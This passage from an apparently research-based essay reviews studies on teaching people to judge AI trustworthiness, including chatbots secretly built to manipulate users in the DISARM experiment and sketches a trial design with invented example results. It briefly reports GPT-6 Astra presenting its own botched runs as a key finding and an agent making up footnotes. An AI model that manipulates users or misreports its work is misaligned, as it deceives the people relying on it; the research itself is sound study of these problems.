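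This suggests that people who expect persuasion may still respond to strong evidence. It doesn't show that Orchinik and Rand's warning would be harmless, because their warning also cast doubt on the model's accuracy and balance. The topics also differ, since many political questions have reasonable arguments on both sides and a person who discounts one side's case may lose little, whereas the evidence against many conspiracy theories is overwhelming.

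Corrections did work less well on people who distrusted AI. Costello and colleagues combined the second experiment with two earlier ones, for a total of 2,594 people who had rated their trust in AI on a seven-point scale before the conversation. Each extra point of trust went with a correction 2.1 points larger. Even among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, belief fell by 10.7 points more than in the control group.

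These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a warning might weaken corrections by reducing general trust. A fall of 0.83 points out of 100 is about 0.05 points on a seven-point scale, which would make a correction about 0.1 points weaker. Even the largest fall within Orchinik and Rand's interval would weaken it by only 0.3 points. A campaign that lowered trust by two points on the seven-point scale would weaken it by about 4 points, roughly a third of the average effect in the second experiment. This calculation assumes that the two trust questions are comparable and that trust itself makes corrections work better, though people who trust AI less may also differ in other ways. If the calculation is roughly right, the bigger risk from a short warning is that people discount the particular chatbot they are talking to, which a question about AI in general may not detect.

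### Playing the part of a language model

Training can go further than a warning by explaining why a chatbot can be persuasive. Fan, Ge and colleagues built LLMimic, described in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a tutorial of about fifteen minutes in which people play a language model in training. Players first predict the next word in a text, then imitate example answers, and finally choose between two acceptable answers to win a higher reward. A wrong choice raises the player's "loss", the measure of error that developers try to reduce in a real model. The tutorial includes examples of stereotypes and manipulation. Like *Bad News*, it also has players produce persuasive messages, here about losing weight.

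The researchers randomly assigned 274 Americans to LLMimic or an eleven-minute video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked with one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money for no particular cause, and one helped book a hotel while promoting certain hotels as "featured". Participants did not hand over any real money.

| Chatbot's aim | Persuaded after the history video | Persuaded after LLMimic |
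|---|---|---|
| Donation to charity | 76% | 69% |
| Money for no cause | 32% | 26% |
| Featured hotel | 60% | 45% |
| All three | 59% | 48% |

Overall, the trained participants had 42% lower odds of being persuaded. Resistance rose in all three scenarios, though the difference was not reliable in any single one. If giving to charity counts as correctly accepting a request and paying the other chatbot counts as a false alarm, discrimination (d′) was 1.16 after the history video and 1.14 after LLMimic, while the criterion (c) rose from −0.12 to 0.07. Blanket cynicism would produce this pattern, although a person can have good reasons for not giving to a charity.

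The amounts people paid are more encouraging. Counting those who paid nothing, the average donation was about $47 after the history video and $50 after LLMimic, while payments to the chatbot with no cause averaged about $20 after the video and $11 after LLMimic. This pattern may reflect discernment, though a few generous participants could have produced the difference, since only 11 people in each group paid that chatbot anything. Trained participants also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than untrained participants did, even though fewer of them chose its featured hotel. Fan and colleagues see some signs of discernment in these results but acknowledge that the tutorial may build a general resistance that also blocks helpful persuasion.

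LLMimic raised scores on a self-rated AI literacy questionnaire from 51.4 to 55.2 out of 70. The largest gain was in feeling able to explain how AI learns from data. People did not feel reliably better at noticing or preventing AI's influence on their decisions, and higher literacy scores did not explain why trained people resisted the chatbot more. People can apparently learn to resist a chatbot without feeling better at it, and feeling knowledgeable about AI may offer little protection.

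Trust in AI fell in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 on a seven-point scale after LLMimic and from 4.91 to 4.54 after the history video. Fan and colleagues suggest that both lessons lowered trust by discussing AI's limitations. The question wording may also have contributed, because only the second question asked about trust based on participants' experience in the study so far. Every participant received one of the lessons, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. It shows only that LLMimic did not reduce trust noticeably more than the history video did.

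### Exposing manipulation during the conversation

An interface can also warn people while a chatbot is manipulating them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, a tag below each manipulative reply labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. They could click on the reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, an explanation of how the tactic might work, and the aim behind it.

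Participants without the interface moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, while those with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. This reduction is larger than in the political experiments, but the interface also gave people much more information. It identified the tactics in the replies they were reading, whereas people given a general warning have to find the tactics themselves.

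The interface also made people more aware of the manipulation. They rated the advice as more biased (5.55 against 4.30 on a seven-point scale) and were less inclined to think the chatbot had good intentions (3.51 against 5.02). These ratings show that people believed the tags, but not that they had learned to detect manipulation unaided. To test that, Smith and colleagues would have had to remove the tags and mix manipulative replies with honest ones. Participants confronted the chatbot about its motives in only 4.6% of their messages and carried on without resistance in 40.5%.

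General trust in AI fell in both groups on nearly every question. But Smith and colleagues measured it again only after telling everyone about the manipulation, so by then people without the interface also knew that an AI had tried to mislead them. The experiment therefore can't show how the tags alone would affect trust. The fall differed between the groups on just one question, whether AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind, where it was larger among people who had used the interface.

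The experiment also lacked an honest chatbot, so it can't show whether people would still accept good advice. Its chatbot recorded which tactic it planned to use before writing each reply, and the interface took its tags from this record. Ordinary chatbots don't supply such a record, so a version for everyday use would need another way to identify tactics. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies themselves, they agreed with each other only moderately, and an automatic classifier's labels hardly matched theirs.

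False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose one reply in 100 is manipulative, and an interface tags 90% of those and 10% of honest replies. Out of 1,000 replies, it would correctly tag 9 and wrongly tag 99. People who believed the tags would reject a lot of honest advice, and others might learn to ignore the tags and lose the protection.

A prebunk given before the conversation would avoid this problem, but people would then have to detect manipulation themselves. *AI Watchdog* (2026) notes that most evidence on prebunking comes from static media, so it is unclear whether the method works in a conversation where helpful and manipulative replies alternate. It also cites five studies with 7,286 people in which inoculation helped them identify emotional manipulation but did not help them tell true from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. This difference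 matters in a conversation because a chatbot can flatter someone in one sentence and give a correct dosage in the next.

### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

Some researchers have counted separately how many right and wrong AI answers people accept after training. Puppart and Aru (2025) did this with 36 Estonian school students in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. Nineteen students spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The others read only a general introduction. All the students then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with a solution from ChatGPT, which they could accept or reject in favour of another answer. Four of the solutions were wrong.

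*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer lesson with 116 students at a French middle school. In a two-hour workshop, students learned how language models work and practised predicting whether a request would produce a good answer, checking the result and revising the request. Two days later, they used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested request, and half of these requests left out information the chatbot needed. The table compares how often students accepted good and bad suggestions, with d′ and c calculated from the averages.

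| Lesson | Group | Good accepted | Bad accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-minute text (ChatGPT's solutions) | Untrained | 81% | 56% | 0.73 | −0.51 |
| | Trained | 63% | 49% | 0.37 | −0.15 |
| Two-hour workshop (suggested requests) | Untrained | 79% | 67% | 0.38 | −0.62 |
| | Trained | 74% | 52% | 0.62 | −0.35 |

Students became stricter after both lessons, but their discernment fell after the text and rose after the workshop. Those who read the text rejected far more correct solutions, a statistically significant difference. They also accepted slightly fewer wrong ones, but that difference could be chance. They judged about 57% of solutions correctly, compared with 62.5% for untrained students. The text still made them feel better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, so their opinions alone would have suggested that the lesson succeeded.

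These estimates come from 36 students, so they are very uncertain. Puppart and Aru also excluded five students who read the training text in under 30 seconds, which may have left the trained group more diligent than the untrained one. That makes the trained group's worse performance more surprising, but it also means the groups may have differed for reasons other than the text.

The workshop's results are more encouraging. Trained students accepted fewer of the bad requests without reliably rejecting more of the good ones. After using a bad request, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for untrained students. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and did slightly better on the problems. However, the test of whether the workshop changed acceptance of bad requests more than acceptance of good ones was inconclusive. Clerc and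 colleagues also had to assign whole classes by timetable, so the classes may have differed from the start.

Telling people to be sceptical in general may do harm. TRR 318's *Study published: Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes two experiments by the psychologists Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau at a German research centre. Participants classified images with the help of an AI whose advice got worse over time. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

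Some brief lessons have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel (2023) in which a five-minute text made people less likely to accept wrong AI advice and less likely to reject right advice. In another experiment (Chiang and Yin, 2021), a short text explaining that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar kinds of data significantly reduced overreliance. Knowing when an AI is likely to fail gives people a reason to doubt some answers and accept others, while a general reminder that AI makes mistakes does not. Chen and colleagues' machine video may have made viewers more selective in a similar way.

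### Learning from AI's failures

A more ambitious proposal is to let learners be fooled. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) applies McGuire's inoculation theory to teaching about AI and argues that explanation alone won't teach people when to trust it. Learners are supposed to go through three phases. They start out enthusiastic and accept what a chatbot writes. They then run into failures that affect them, such as an invented citation in their own work or flattering agreement with a bad idea. Finally, they learn to decide for each task whether to accept an answer, check it or ask a human expert. For example, they might accept a birthday poem with little checking but take a contract clause to an expert.

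The failures are meant to act as the weakened dose in an inoculation. Komissarov compares only telling students that chatbots invent facts to McGuire's supportive defence, which gave little protection. But McGuire's refutational defence was also just a text, and readers didn't have to be fooled first. The theory supports showing learners a misleading example and refuting it, but the claim that they must suffer from the mistake themselves needs separate evidence.

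So far, that evidence consists of informal observations from Komissarov's own courses. Students accepted AI output uncritically at first, became frustrated when it failed, and ended up trusting it for some tasks and checking it for others. There was no comparison group, and students who use chatbots for several weeks might learn this without any planned failures. Komissarov says the application to AI has not been tested empirically and leaves open whether lessons as short as the prebunking videos would be enough.

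Seeing failures can also mislead people. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, bizarre mistakes put parents off a mostly useful chatbot. If a teacher shows only failures, students get a biased sample of what the system can do. They would also need to see it succeed, especially at tasks they expected it to fail.

In *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) explicitly aim for calibrated trust and treat too little trust as a failure, as well as too much. In their proposed lessons, students might sort animal cards by hand, draw the sorting rules as a diagram and then write them as a program, to see why a system makes particular mistakes. The lessons draw on research into teaching and trust, but Haritz and colleagues have not tested whether they improve students' decisions about when to rely on AI.

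## How an intervention could target both errors, and how to test it

We have enough evidence to design a prebunk against both overattribution and underattribution, but nobody has tested one. It would combine refutations like McGuire's with the sort of practice that seemed to help French school students judge requests to a chatbot. Each part has some support, but the combination could still fail.

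### Why a lesson against hype is not enough

Suppose a test lists 40 capabilities, 20 that current AI systems have and 20 that they lack, and asks people which ones AI has. The table gives invented results for a group before any lesson, after a lesson that only debunks hype, and after a lesson that covers both errors.

| | Credited, of the 20 AI has | Credited, of the 20 AI lacks | Correct answers | d′ | c |
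|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson | 12 | 8 | 60% | 0.51 | 0 |
| After a lesson only on hype | 8 | 4 | 60% | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| After a two-sided lesson | 15 | 5 | 75% | 1.35 | 0 |

The lesson on hype reduces overattribution from 8 capabilities to 4. But people also deny 12 of the capabilities that AI has, up from 8, so they get no more answers right. Their d′ still rises slightly, because getting the same number right with a stricter threshold takes slightly better discernment. If the test had listed only capabilities that AI lacks, the lesson on hype would have looked better than the other lesson, with 4 errors instead of 5. A trial should therefore report both kinds of error as well as d′.

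Some of the advice teachers already have is one-sided. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *The effects of anthropomorphisation on students’ mental models of AI* recommends replacing words such as "understands" and "creates" with "processes" and "generates", and not describing AI systems as having too much agency. It has no matching advice for students who underestimate AI. Its sample description of a chatbot could even lead more students to do so, because it wrongly states that the system compares each prompt to the text it was trained on. A student who believed this might conclude that a chatbot can only find sentences somebody has already written.

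One-sided warnings can also lower trust without protecting readers. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, had Americans read a biased ChatGPT article supporting trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. Some first read a 174-word passage explaining why AI-generated text can be biased or false. In two experiments with 1,223 people, the passage lowered general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. Correcting the article afterwards did reduce its influence, but only the two together removed it entirely.

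The first experiment also tested a 169-word passage on AI's strengths, which did not raise trust. General praise of AI is therefore unlikely to correct underattribution. A two-sided lesson would have to address specific arguments for and against AI's abilities.

### Four misleading arguments and some practice

The lesson would cover four arguments, two about what AI can do and two about what it feels. It would warn people about each argument, show them a mild example and refute it.

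A staged demonstration can make people overestimate a system. The example could be a video of a robot folding one shirt, with the caption "Robots can now do your laundry". The refutation would explain that the video shows one success under conditions the makers chose. To judge the caption, a viewer would need to know how many attempts failed, whether a person was controlling the robot, and whether it could fold a different shirt.

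A silly mistake can make people underestimate a system. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from the research group Epoch AI's tests of AI on its own staff's work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. GPT-6 Astra also met 65% of the criteria Epoch uses to judge its employees' work, tied for the highest score, but someone who heard only about the mistake might think the system useless for research. The refutation would explain that a mistake no competent person would make is weak evidence of how an AI system does on other tasks.

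The other two arguments treat a chatbot's statements about itself as proof, either that it has feelings ("I'm scared you'll forget me") or that it has none ("As an AI, I have no feelings"). The lesson would refute both by explaining that training can produce either statement, whether or not it is true. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* uses the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in fluent language, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. The lesson should also include the review's caveat that this tendency doesn't make every psychological description of an AI system wrong.

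After the refutations, people would practise on about sixteen claims and get feedback on each. In half of the capability claims, the misleading argument should lead to a true conclusion, so that people don't just become cynical and reject every polished demonstration. Such a demonstration may show something a robot really does well. Guo and colleagues' briefing included a similar reminder. For the claims about feelings, the feedback would address how much the chatbot's statement should count as evidence, not whether the chatbot feels anything.

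Some direct evidence supports teaching people where AI does well and badly. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of how people deal with AI's mistakes. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and in one study they helped people spot errors and rely on AI appropriately in three areas. The evidence is limited, and the descriptions covered only failures.

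A lesson with four refutations and sixteen practice claims would probably take about twenty minutes. That would suit a school or workplace but would be too long for an advertisement, and a version short enough for an advertisement would probably have to drop the practice.

### Capability questions and their expiry dates

The test needs questions about AI capabilities that have a known answer on a known date, and mathematics supplies some of the clearest. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture concerns polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. Walking along the edges of a cube from one corner to the opposite one takes at least three steps. The conjecture held that the number of steps needed to walk between any two corners of a polytope is at most some polynomial in its number of dimensions and sides, which would keep that number from growing too fast. In 2010 the mathematician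 Gil Kalai ran a public online collaboration that tried to prove or disprove this. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released an AI disproof on 24 November 2026, along with a proof of a different conjecture that Kalai's other collaboration had studied.

For things AI can't do, Epoch's tests are useful because they use ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six leading models met the group's standard for employees on any task. Sample questions could look like this:

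| Claim shown to participants | Answer | Evidence | When to check again |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has settled a question that a public collaboration of mathematicians could not | True | Kalai, November 2026 | If someone finds an error in the disproof |
| AI can do a research group's regular work as well as the group expects of its staff | False | Hong, November 2026 | Whenever a leading model comes out |
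| No AI can usually make a basic chart that a research group would accept | False | Hong and colleagues, October 2026 | If the group stops accepting them |
| AI agents can't move a finished article with footnotes from Google Docs to a newsletter site | True in February 2026 | Epoch AI, February 2026 | Before any use |

Two of these claims credit AI with something and two deny it something, and each pair has one true claim and one false one. With ten claims of each kind, the 40-item test could distinguish people who think highly of AI from people who tend to agree with whatever they read.

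Small changes in a test item's wording can change the correct answer. Claude Fable 5.1 made an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch dropped that task from its tests and now partly automates it. But when asked to design a graphic in Epoch's style, the same model produced a cluttered one. "AI can make charts" would therefore be a poor test item, because both answers are defensible. The correct answer also depends on the pass mark. Hong and colleagues call a score of 65% "still a failed task", so the test could also ask people what share of the criteria the best models met. Someone who answered 10% would be underestimating the models, while someone who answered 100% would be overestimating them.

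The last row of the table comes from Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), in which one agent copied the main text but made up the footnotes. The article gave AI a 10% chance of managing the whole job by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by about mid-2028. Forecasts like these are a good way to set an expiry date for a test item. If each of the 20 missing capabilities had a 10% chance of arriving before the follow-up, two would arrive on average, and the chance of at least one arriving would be about 88% if they arrived independently.

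Some answers change with little warning. The title of Black and Xue (2026), *Any Proof of Polynomial Hirsch Must be Completely Incoherent*, suggests that mathematicians were still discussing in July 2026 what a proof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture would have to look like. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that researchers disagreed about whether the conjecture was true. The statement "No AI has settled this conjecture" stopped being true on 24 November.

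Most changes go in this direction, because statements about what AI can't do keep becoming false, while a statement that AI has done something stays true. An old answer key therefore penalises people who follow the news. If five of the 20 missing capabilities arrived before the follow-up and the researchers kept the old key, someone who knew every current answer would score 35 out of 40. Someone equally well informed at the start who had heard nothing since would score 40. The researchers would need to rescore the changed items and keep spare ones ready so that the test still had enough capabilities that AI lacks.

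### Testing how people respond to evidence of sentience

There is no answer key for sentience, but researchers can test whether people respond more to strong evidence than to weak evidence. Participants would read short reports about imaginary AI systems. In the weak reports, a system says that it is in pain, or that it feels nothing, after its developers trained it to give that answer. In the stronger reports, a system also says one or the other, but its developers trained it to give neither answer, and when researchers repeatedly changed its internal states without telling it, its descriptions changed to match.

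The stronger reports don't prove that a system has feelings, since it could describe its states accurately without feeling them. But unlike the weak ones, they meet Šekrst's condition that a statement should depend on the state it describes. The question would ask people to suppose that a computer could have feelings, then rate from −10 to +10 how much the report weakens or strengthens the case that this one does. Without that supposition, someone who shares Seth's doubts about computational functionalism could reasonably give every report a zero.

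These invented averages show how the results might look:

| Report | Before a lesson | Good lesson | One-sided lesson | Lesson that causes cynicism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained claim of pain | +5 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Trained denial | −4 | −1 | −4 | −1 |
| Claim that matches internal states | +6 | +6 | +6 | +1 |
| Denial that matches internal states | −5 | −5 | −5 | −1 |

Before the lesson, people hardly distinguish a trained claim from a better-supported one, with a gap of one point. After a good lesson, the gap is five points for claims and four for denials. After the one-sided lesson, the gap for denials is only one point, because people have learned to doubt only the chatbots that say they feel something. After the last lesson, there is no gap. An average over all the reports would hide these differences, so the researchers should publish the gaps for claims and denials separately.

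Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance that today's chatbots feel anything can do as well on this test as someone who thinks the chance is 30%. Rating the evidence also avoids the floor effect seen with Chen and colleagues' machine video, because people who think chatbots have no feelings can still learn to give less weight to a trained denial. The scale can detect the users Pollak and colleagues worry about, who take a denial as a sign that the system is hiding something and would therefore give it a positive number.

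One weakness of the test is that people might learn that they are expected to approve of internal measurements and give high ratings to any report that mentions them. A few reports should therefore describe measurements that have nothing to do with what the system says, such as how warm its processor gets.

### A trial that could fail

Researchers would randomly assign people to the two-sided lesson, the lesson on hype alone, or a control lesson of the same length and format on another subject, such as reading food labels. Unlike the history video in Fan and colleagues' experiment, the control lesson shouldn't mention AI, because that might change trust in AI too.

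Capability, agency and sentience need separate scales, because readers who learn that a system has agency tend to assume it also has feelings. The 40 items would cover capability, and the ratings of evidence would cover sentience. For agency, participants would predict what a real AI agent did after something blocked its first attempt at a goal. In some cases the agent would have found another route, and in others it would have stopped and waited for instructions.

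People would also rate their confidence in each answer about capability and agency, from 50% to 100%, so that the researchers could compare confidence with accuracy.

A further task would measure how people use AI's answers. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) offers a good model. The researchers gave 400 Americans two logic questions from a law school admission test and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count by eye. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again for a possible bonus. The researchers showed both good and bad advice and looked at cases where it differed from the person's first answer, to see whether people changed their minds when they should have.

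Bo and colleagues summarise the results as the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice. The trial should publish both rates, because the ratio alone can mislead. Suppose people follow 60% of good advice and 40% of bad advice, for a ratio of 1.5. After a lesson they follow 30% and 15%, and the ratio rises to 2. But if good and bad advice are equally common, they would now make the right choice 57.5% of the time, down from 60%.

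It should also record whether people check the advice. Blanchard and colleagues point out that nearly all studies measure reliance, but few directly measure whether people doubted an answer or verified it. Someone may doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the mistake. Each piece of advice could have a button that opens a source. Clicks would show who looked, and the final answers would show whether looking helped.

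Half of each group would take all the tests straight after the lesson and again a month later. The other half would take them only after a month, because an immediate test can make the effect last. The second half's results matter more for lessons outside a laboratory. Researchers would also use two matched sets of items and vary which set participants got first, so that an easier second set couldn't be mistaken for an improvement.

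Such a trial would have to be large. Each group would need about 390 people at the follow-up for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Three lessons and two testing schedules make six groups, or about 2,340 people. If half the participants dropped out within a month, as in some of the earlier experiments, the researchers would have to recruit about 4,700. Detecting a difference of 0.1, closer to what most inoculation studies suggest, would take four times as many. Screening for people with strong views in either direction would help, since a lesson can't correct errors that participants don't make.

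The researchers should publish their criteria for failure before starting. The lesson would fail if people first tested a month after it had no better d′ than the control group. It would also fail if d′ rose but people credited AI with fewer of the capabilities it has, or if they rejected more good advice without making better decisions overall. It would fail at calibration if confidence rose more than accuracy. On sentience, it would fail if people ignored strong and weak evidence alike, or discounted only claims of sentience or only denials of it. If the two-sided lesson did no better than the lesson on hype, the extra material would not be worth teaching. In each case the researchers should decide beforehand how large a loss they could tolerate, because harm is easy to miss in a small sample.

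### Notices and product design

Changing the product may be easier than teaching its users. A company can put a notice on the first screen, where it reaches everyone who opens the product, and can update it the day the software changes, so it would not go out of date the way a lesson does. A notice such as "This version can read photographs but can't look up today's trains" would correct both errors.

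Most existing notices are much vaguer. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment such a label did not reduce a chatbot's influence. Results for general disclaimers conflict. Spearing and colleagues found no effect from ChatGPT's disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Blanchard and colleagues describe a similar result among medical students making diagnoses. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, however, a reminder to verify the advice made people follow more of the good advice and less of the bad on the logic questions, though it did not help reliably with the jars. They also warn that people may stop noticing a message that appears under every answer.

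More elaborate designs did not do better in that experiment. Highlighting the words the model was least sure of, or giving only the reasoning and leaving people to work out the answer, made people reject more bad advice on the logic questions. Both designs also tended to make people reject more good advice, though that increase could be due to chance. Across the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, sources were more useful than explanations. Sources make an answer easier to check, whereas explanations can make people trust right and wrong answers alike.

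A product's personality also affects how much people rely on it. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) cites studies in which people relied more on systems that used human-like language or that researchers presented as an expert or companion. In its own experiment, people relied less on an AI presented as having values. Designers can use such methods to raise or lower reliance, but this only shifts people's bias unless they follow good advice more often than bad.

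Another limit of notices and designs is that they reach only people who use the product. Someone who is sure that AI can't translate a letter may never open the program and find out that it can, but a lesson at school or work could reach that person. The two approaches would probably work best together. A trial could test this by showing a specific notice to a random half of each group during the advice task.

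### Who writes the questions, and who profits from the answers?

A critic could object that whoever chooses the 40 capabilities decides the result. If the capabilities AI lacks are all absurd and the ones it has are all obscure, any group will seem to underestimate AI. Researchers who write both the lesson and the test may also unintentionally write questions that favor the lesson, a problem that already affects the studies of *Bad News*.

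One remedy is to have different teams write the lesson and the test. The team writing the test would not see the lesson. It would draw claims at random from advertisements, news articles and social media posts, with enough from both enthusiasts and sceptics, and then test the AI systems to find out which claims are true. It could use familiarity ratings from a pilot group to match true claims with false ones. The researchers should publish the results for each claim separately, so that readers can exclude any claims they think are unfair and check whether the conclusion still holds.

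Records of AI's failures are a convenient but lopsided source of claims. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) searched 1,339 reports in a public database of AI incidents for cases where people had relied on AI without adequate checking. The opposite error, such as a patient ignoring a chatbot's correct advice to see a doctor, rarely produces an incident report, so a team using such a database would write a lesson mostly about hype.

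Companies also have a stake in the answers, but they don't always favor the same one. The Raspberry Pi Foundation notes that developers may benefit when people see AI as human-like, because people are then more willing to use it. The maker of a companion chatbot could profit from users who think it loves them, yet prefer the public to believe that it feels nothing, since a product that could suffer might bring legal duties. A company can also gain from exaggerating a system's agency. Blanchard and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada argued that its website chatbot was a separate entity, so the airline was not to blame for misleading information the chatbot gave a customer. The tribunal rejected the argument.

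Commercial interest can enter the classroom as well. Komissarov used Anthropic's Claude as a co-instructor in courses on when to trust AI, and openly says so. Komissarov also cites an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude in which users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to undermine their judgement. If that is typical, a company guided by user ratings has little reason to pay for lessons that make users more careful.

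People outside the industry also have interests. Epoch's staff were judging whether AI could do their own jobs, and teachers, doctors and journalists might be in the same position if they wrote the items. Excluding everyone with a stake would leave hardly anyone who understood the tasks. It would be more practical to let AI companies and their critics each nominate claims, and have a third party test them with funding that neither side controls. Testing a claim matters more than who made it. For example, OpenAI benefits from the publicity around its disproof of the Hirsch conjecture, but any mathematician can check whether the disproof is correct.

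That remedy doesn't extend to sentience, where no test can settle a disagreement. A panel that included both people who doubt that computers can feel anything and people who expect conscious AI soon would have to rank the evidence by strength. The test would include only pairs of reports that both camps ranked the same way. If they couldn't agree on enough pairs, the trial would have to leave sentience out.
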